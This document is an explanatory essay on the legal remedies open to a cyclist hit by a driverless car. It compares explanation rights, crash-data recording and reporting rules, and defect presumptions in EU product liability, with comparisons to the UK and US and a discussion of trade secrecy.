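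A court would probably hold that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a driverless car's decisions near a passing cyclist. The GDPR's preamble describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples. The car only estimates where the bicycle will be in two seconds, as it would for any other rider. Article 22 also permits solely automated decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A passing cyclist has no contract with the car's operator and hasn't given consent, so if Article 22 covered every turn near a cyclist, driverless cars would be illegal wherever no law authorised such decisions with suitable safeguards. One of the usual safeguards is a right to human intervention, which couldn't help the cyclist half a second before a collision.

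The cyclist may get more from the ordinary right of access in Article 15, which applies whether or not there was a decision. It entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and footage in which the cyclist is identifiable should qualify, though the company may have to blur other people. The labels and predicted paths that the software attached to the cyclist may be personal data too, since the Court of Justice of the European Union treats data that a company generates about someone as covered by the GDPR. The right of access won't help if the company has already deleted the recording.

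Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's limits on automated decisions, but people can still ask for information and human intervention when such a decision affects them significantly. British courts may take the phone-contract ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

### Why the AI Act hardly covers cars

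The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, limits this right to decisions that an organisation bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

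Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not driverless cars. The closest entry is point 2, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that point. So the cyclist couldn't use this right against the car's operator, or against a city whose AI controlled the traffic lights. A homeowner who lost cover over a roof score couldn't use it either, because the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance.

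The Act leaves road vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July amendments, under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk systems in approved vehicles, and the duties on logging and transparency are not among them. The European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109* set out that officials who write future vehicle-approval rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". That could eventually lead to strong duties for carmakers, but the cyclist can't rely on it now. The amendments also moved machinery, which includes factory robots, into the same group as vehicles.

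The rules that define the systems in Annex III as high-risk start to apply on 2 December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86's impact to remain limited because it overlaps with the GDPR's right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That is a sensible test for explanations generally, and a vague statement that the car "operated as designed" would fail it.

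### What the car has to record, and for whom

The strength of an explanation or a lawsuit depends on the record behind it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules require each vehicle to carry a data storage system that keeps safety-relevant data "available for oversight", according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

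A drafting proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The adopted text may differ in detail because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators changed the recording specifications again in June. Seven seconds would probably cover the car's whole approach to the cyclist, since a car at 10 metres per second travels 70 metres in that time. It would also have covered the Tempe crash from first detection to impact.

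Images alone wouldn't show which path the software predicted for the cyclist, so an expert would also need its outputs or the software itself.

The forum adopted the rules in two versions. One belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan and accept each other's vehicle approvals. A UN official told AFP that this version should enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and it takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley. Neither version covers driver assistance, so a cyclist hit by a level 2 car would need other rules. The word "oversight" also suggests access for authorities, so the cyclist would still have to obtain the recording through data protection law or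 a court.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an approval and licensing system for self-driving vehicles. It lets ministers require companies to collect and share safety information, but leaves most of the details to later regulations. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and the penalties are higher in some cases where someone dies or is seriously injured. Inspectors can investigate incidents and demand evidence, but they do this to reduce future risks, not to assign blame, so their work may not settle the cyclist's claim. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

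The main federal rule in the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash within five days of learning of it if the vehicle struck a cyclist and its automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule covers level 2 systems as well as driverless ones. A letter of complaint from the cyclist can start the five days, even if the company hasn't verified the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

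The order does not require a company to record anything, but a company that lacks information the form requires has to explain why. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. The cyclist could therefore find the crash in a public database and still not learn what happened. Tesla blacks out nearly every driver-assistance narrative, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's request that companies mark only the specific words that need protection.

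The order runs for three years from April 2025. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA asks for a three-year renewal of the separate approval it needs to collect the reports. It defends extending the deadline from one day to five by saying that its own follow-up often took several days anyway. It also says that valuable information could be lost without reports within five days.

Federal rules may eventually require more. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for safety and transparency, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that a month later the transport secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes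 a three-year project to gather data for the first federal performance standards, so those standards will not come soon.

### Proving a defect in the European Union

The cyclist's best new tool in the EU is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on defective products. Under a correction published in May, it applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier cars stay under the 1985 rules, which have no comparable presumptions, and for the first few years they will be many of the cars that could hit a cyclist. The Directive treats software as a product, so a later software update might count as a new product, but courts will have to decide that.

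A robotaxi company that builds its own cars counts as a manufacturer even if it never sells one. It has to pay for an injury if its car was defective and the defect caused the injury. A car is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. This standard concerns how the car behaves, so an injured cyclist doesn't necessarily have to show what went wrong inside the car's neural network. The company can also owe money for the damaged bicycle, unless the cyclist used it only for work, as a courier might.

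The cyclist first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a police report and a witness's statement. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The cyclist's lawyer might ask for the camera footage, the tracked objects, the planned trajectories and the software version. The court can also order the company to present this material in an easily understandable form, which matters when the raw log contains millions of numbers.

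Several findings can then spare the cyclist part of the proof:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The car was defective |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The car was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary conditions caused the injury | The car was defective |
| The car was defective, and the injury is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the injury |
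| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

If the company refuses to hand over the planned trajectories, the court presumes that the car was defective. It will probably also presume that the defect caused the collision, since collisions are a typical result of defects in driving software. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, but would have trouble doing so without revealing the data it withheld.

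If the company never recorded the trajectories, it has none to disclose, so it hasn't failed to disclose anything. Without a duty to record, a company could therefore protect itself by recording less. The UN rules should make this harder, at least for the data they list.

Now suppose the company discloses everything. The log shows that the software labelled the cyclist correctly four seconds before impact, predicted that the cyclist would slow down, and turned the car. Nobody can say why the network made that prediction. The rule in the last row of the table can help the cyclist. In the Directive's preamble, the European Union lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and says that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The cyclist still has to show that a defect is likely, and evidence that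 the car turned across a visible cyclist who had the right of way would be a good start.

How much this helps depends on the country, because the Directive doesn't define "likely". If the evidence makes a defect 60% probable, the cyclist would win on that point in Ireland anyway, because a civil claimant there has to show that something is more probable than not. A German court normally has to be fully convinced, so 60% would usually fail without the presumption.

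The company could rebut the presumption with the same recording. If a lorry hid the cyclist until half a second before impact, a car turning at 5 metres per second had 2.5 metres left. With a reaction time of a quarter of a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needed

5 × 0.25 + 5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75 metres

The car couldn't have stopped in time. The cyclist's lawyer might then ask why it approached a hidden cycle lane at that speed, which shifts the argument from how well the car detected the cyclist to how cautiously it was driving.

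A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Engineers can discover by testing that a car misjudges cyclists, even if they cannot find the flaw in the learned system's weights or explain it, so opacity alone may not support this defence. The test includes knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its cars has to keep up with new knowledge. Member states may abolish the defence for some products, and those that had already done so may keep their rules.

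After the crash, the company may well improve its software. Under the Directive, a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. This protects a company that repairs its cars quickly, but the cyclist could still use the differences between the two versions as evidence.

### The same claim in London and Phoenix

The Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but the cyclist might not need it. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer has to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist has to prove that the car caused the injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the problem of explaining the software passes to the insurer.

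This rule covers only vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving. A cyclist hit by a car in an early road trial may have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can also pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame.

In Phoenix the cyclist would rely mainly on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. This material may include source code, internal emails and test results, which can reveal much more than a short explanation. The judge can limit requests that are out of proportion to the case. Discovery begins only after the cyclist has sued, and the cyclist may need an expensive expert to interpret the material.

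American law also treats missing evidence differently from EU law. If a company disobeys an order to produce data, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established. But if the company failed to preserve the data, the judge can presume it was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Tesla told the claimants in the Key Largo case that it had no detailed record, and claimants in that position could find such intent hard to prove. The EU's presumption of a defect doesn't depend on intent, but it applies only to evidence the company still has.

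The cyclist must then prove a defect or negligence under state law. Many state courts let a jury infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident, even if nobody can identify the fault. The inference resembles the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions, but a jury may reject the inference.

### The case for trade secrecy

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it is valuable because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Driving software often qualifies. A company may have spent years collecting recordings and training networks, and a rival with the weights could copy the system in an afternoon. The cyclist's expert may also work for competitors. Detailed knowledge of a network's weaknesses could help someone fool it, and recordings show other people who never agreed to appear in a lawsuit.

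These are good reasons not to publish the weights, but they apply much less to the record of one crash. A competitor could learn little of use from when the car braked or how it labeled the cyclist. NHTSA similarly concluded that, outside the three protected fields, its crash form contains the kind of information the public can already get from police and crash databases. The narrative can contain secrets, but several of Tesla's large rivals publish theirs almost unredacted, so carmakers can evidently describe a crash without serious commercial harm.

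A court can also show secrets to a few people without publishing them. In trade-secret cases, EU judges can restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The product liability Directive likewise lets courts take measures to keep disclosed information confidential. For driving software, an expert could run edited recordings on the company's computers and take away only the results. This would keep the weights secret, but somebody would have to check that the company had supplied the same version of the software that was in the car.

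The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in the phone-contract case. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts questions about when and how this handover should happen, and an extra burden on the authorities. In practice, an authority without machine-learning experts may have to rely on the company's claim about what is secret.

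### Explanation, data or compensation?

An explanation puts the least burden on the cyclist, but the company writes it. In the phone-contract case, the agency's information contradicted what its system had done, and the customer found out only because the phone company had refused the contract. A cyclist who receives a false explanation may have no such clue.

Explanations matter most when the process is as important as the result. Chesterman's *Opacity* gives the example of a sentencing algorithm, whose outcome a convicted person can rightly challenge if nobody can explain in court why it is just. By contrast, when a self-driving car turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, the injury is equally bad whatever computation led to the turn, and a good explanation doesn't pay for treatment. It would still help the cyclist judge whether the car is likely to do this again.

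Of the three remedies, only giving data to an independent expert lets someone outside the company test what caused the crash, for instance by rerunning the software with the parked van removed. Rerunning a driving system takes specialised staff and equipment. If that work cost €30,000 and the cyclist's claim were worth €20,000, to use invented figures, few lawyers would recommend it. Access to data is therefore most useful to those who handle many crashes, such as insurers and public investigators, or in cases where someone has died.

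Liability without proof of cause gets money to the cyclist fastest. Britain's insurer rule works this way, and so does German law, which generally makes the registered keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries its operation causes, even if nobody was at fault. The new Directive leaves such national rules in place. The company or its insurer then pays for crashes that nobody can explain, which gives it a reason to reduce them. But an insurer can pay quickly without ever asking why the car turned, and even if it investigates, it has no general duty to publish what it finds.

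An injured person may still need the recording under a compensation scheme, because both the British rule and the EU Directive allow a smaller payout if that person was partly at fault. If the company says the cyclist rode through a red light, the car's cameras may hold the only evidence that the light was green.
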